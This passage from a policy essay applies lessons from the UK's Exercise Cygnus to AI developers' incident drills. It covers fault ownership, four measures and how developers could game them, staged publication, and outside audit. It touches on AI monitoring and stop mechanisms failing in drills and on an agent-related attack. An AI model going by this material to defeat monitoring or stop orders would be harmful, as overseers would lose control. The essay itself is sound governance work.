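In October 2016, the British government rehearsed for a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days and involved more than 950 people. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes what happened after the exercise.

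The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but nobody at the meeting mentioned this conclusion. They did ask for a board of officials to improve preparations, and its work was supposed to finish in early 2018.

The board produced a draft law and made some progress on managing large numbers of deaths. It then did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The unfinished work included extra capacity in social care, which exercises had repeatedly identified as a problem.

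People can reasonably disagree about how much this mattered. Cygnus simulated a different disease from Covid-19, and its scenario began too late in the outbreak for players to practise stopping the spread. Neither Cygnus nor any other British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, so officials could have acted on all 22 lessons and still had no way to trace the contacts of thousands of infected people.

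On the other hand, care homes need extra staff in a severe pandemic whichever virus causes it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls the narrow scenario a fundamental flaw, but also concludes that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had run exercises properly and acted on what it learned. This conclusion is a judgement that can't be verified, and it is more convincing for social care than for testing.

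Earlier in 2016, a smaller exercise called Alice had covered some of what the larger exercise left out. It dealt with the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. The Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how the UK might slow a dangerous new disease.

Players who worked backwards might have been more likely to ask. If they had taken the 200,000 deaths as their failure state, they would have had to explain the first six weeks, when the virus was spreading and somebody might have slowed it. They might still not have asked if the organisers had written "flu" into the failure state.

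### Why known faults stay unrepaired

In both cases, people had found the important faults and written them down. An exercise can reveal a fault in an afternoon, but repairing it may take money, staff and years of someone's attention, and the person who finds the fault often has none of these.

Everyone agreed that the buses were needed, but no one was responsible for providing them. After Cygnus, a board was responsible for meeting the needs the exercise had identified, but its existence may have made matters worse by reassuring people. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had believed that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure".

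Officials also had other emergencies to prepare for. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that planning for a no-deal Brexit had helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to pandemic work. The Inquiry accepted some benefits, such as larger stocks of medicines. But it found that the repairs were already going to miss their deadline, and that the government relied on stopping work on one emergency to prepare for another. An AI developer that moves its safety engineers to each new launch could easily do the same.

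A developer can reduce this risk by giving each fault an owner, a budget, a deadline and a test. Writing a new procedure should not count as a repair. If a stop order fails in a drill, the fault should stay open until the order works in another drill.

### Four measures for AI developers

A developer could report four results after an exercise without describing its systems in detail. All of them are open to manipulation.

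| Measure | How a developer could game it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice, from the first planted sign to the first report | Plant an obvious sign, or start the clock at the first alert | An outsider plants the sign and keeps the time |
| Time to decide, from that report until the order reaches whoever must act | Brief the decision-makers in advance, or stop everything at every alert | Add harmless injects and report the false alarms |
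| Share of faults repaired by a set date | List many trivial faults, or count a written plan as a repair | Fix the list when the exercise ends and retest each repair |
| Result of an unannounced repeat | Hint at the date, or run several repeats and report the best | An outsider picks the date and scenario, and the developer reports every attempt |

The first result can depend heavily on when timing starts. OpenAI took between 12 and 36 hours to connect its agents with the July attack on Hugging Face, counting from the alert on 19 July, or nine days, counting from the start of the attack.

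The share of faults repaired can be just as misleading. In the invented case, a fault that disables both the monitoring and the stop mechanism accounts for 65% of the risk. Suppose an exercise finds ten faults, including this one, and the developer repairs the other nine. The developer can report a repair rate of 90%, although at least 65% of the risk remains. Its report should therefore list the most serious faults separately.

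Reporting only the best repeat makes a weak organisation look strong. If a team has a 40% chance of passing each time, the chance that it passes at least one of five independent repeats is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

One faster time is also poor evidence of progress, because a team that had not improved would still beat its previous time on about half of its repeat drills. Faster times on repeats of five different drills would be better evidence, because a team that had not improved would have only about a 1 in 32 chance of beating all five previous times.

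Speed and quality need separate measures because, as the weekly huddles showed, one can improve without the other.

### Publishing the results

Secrecy kept the British findings from some of the people who needed them. Only eight of 42 local emergency forums had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. It did not learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. The association's chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

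The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and an action plan naming who will do what within six months, unless national security prevents it. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked a related recommendation for regular reports on preparedness as closed, but it did not mark this one as closed.

Developers have a stronger reason for secrecy than most councils do. If a company announced that its stop order did not reach a particular data centre, an attacker would know to target it. But the operator of a payments network that uses the company's agents also needs to know quickly.

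The developer could release the results in stages. It would tell affected companies and the regulator about a serious fault immediately, publish the timings and the number of faults within three months, and describe each fault after repairing it. Without a deadline, though, a fault too dangerous to publish could stay secret and unrepaired indefinitely. An outside reviewer could check every few months whether the secrecy is still justified.

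Publishing results may also lead a company that expects bad headlines to choose an easier exercise, which will improve its results but not its readiness. Readers can detect this only if the company publishes the exercise's failure state along with the results.

### Review by outsiders

California's law on frontier models does not require anyone outside a company to audit its exercises, so a developer could comply without letting a reviewer watch one. The law may still help outside reviewers gain access, because a large developer's published safety framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it responds to critical safety incidents.

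Voluntary agreements can go further, but the company sets the terms. For example, OpenAI could remove confidential details from the outside report on the July attack. The researchers also did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, which an auditor of exercises would most need to see. An agreement to audit exercises should cover the staff logs and the list of faults, and let the auditor say publicly if the company has withheld something important.

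An auditor who arrives after the exercise can check the times and retest the repairs, but can't do much about a scenario that was too easy. The Inquiry wants outside experts to challenge the plans for government exercises before they take place. Experts reviewing an AI developer's exercise could question the failure state and the fault tree, and reject responses that would not work in practice, such as the asset sales the ECB found in banks' plans. They would need to include people who know the services at risk, because an AI specialist may not notice that a payments network has nobody qualified to run it by hand.
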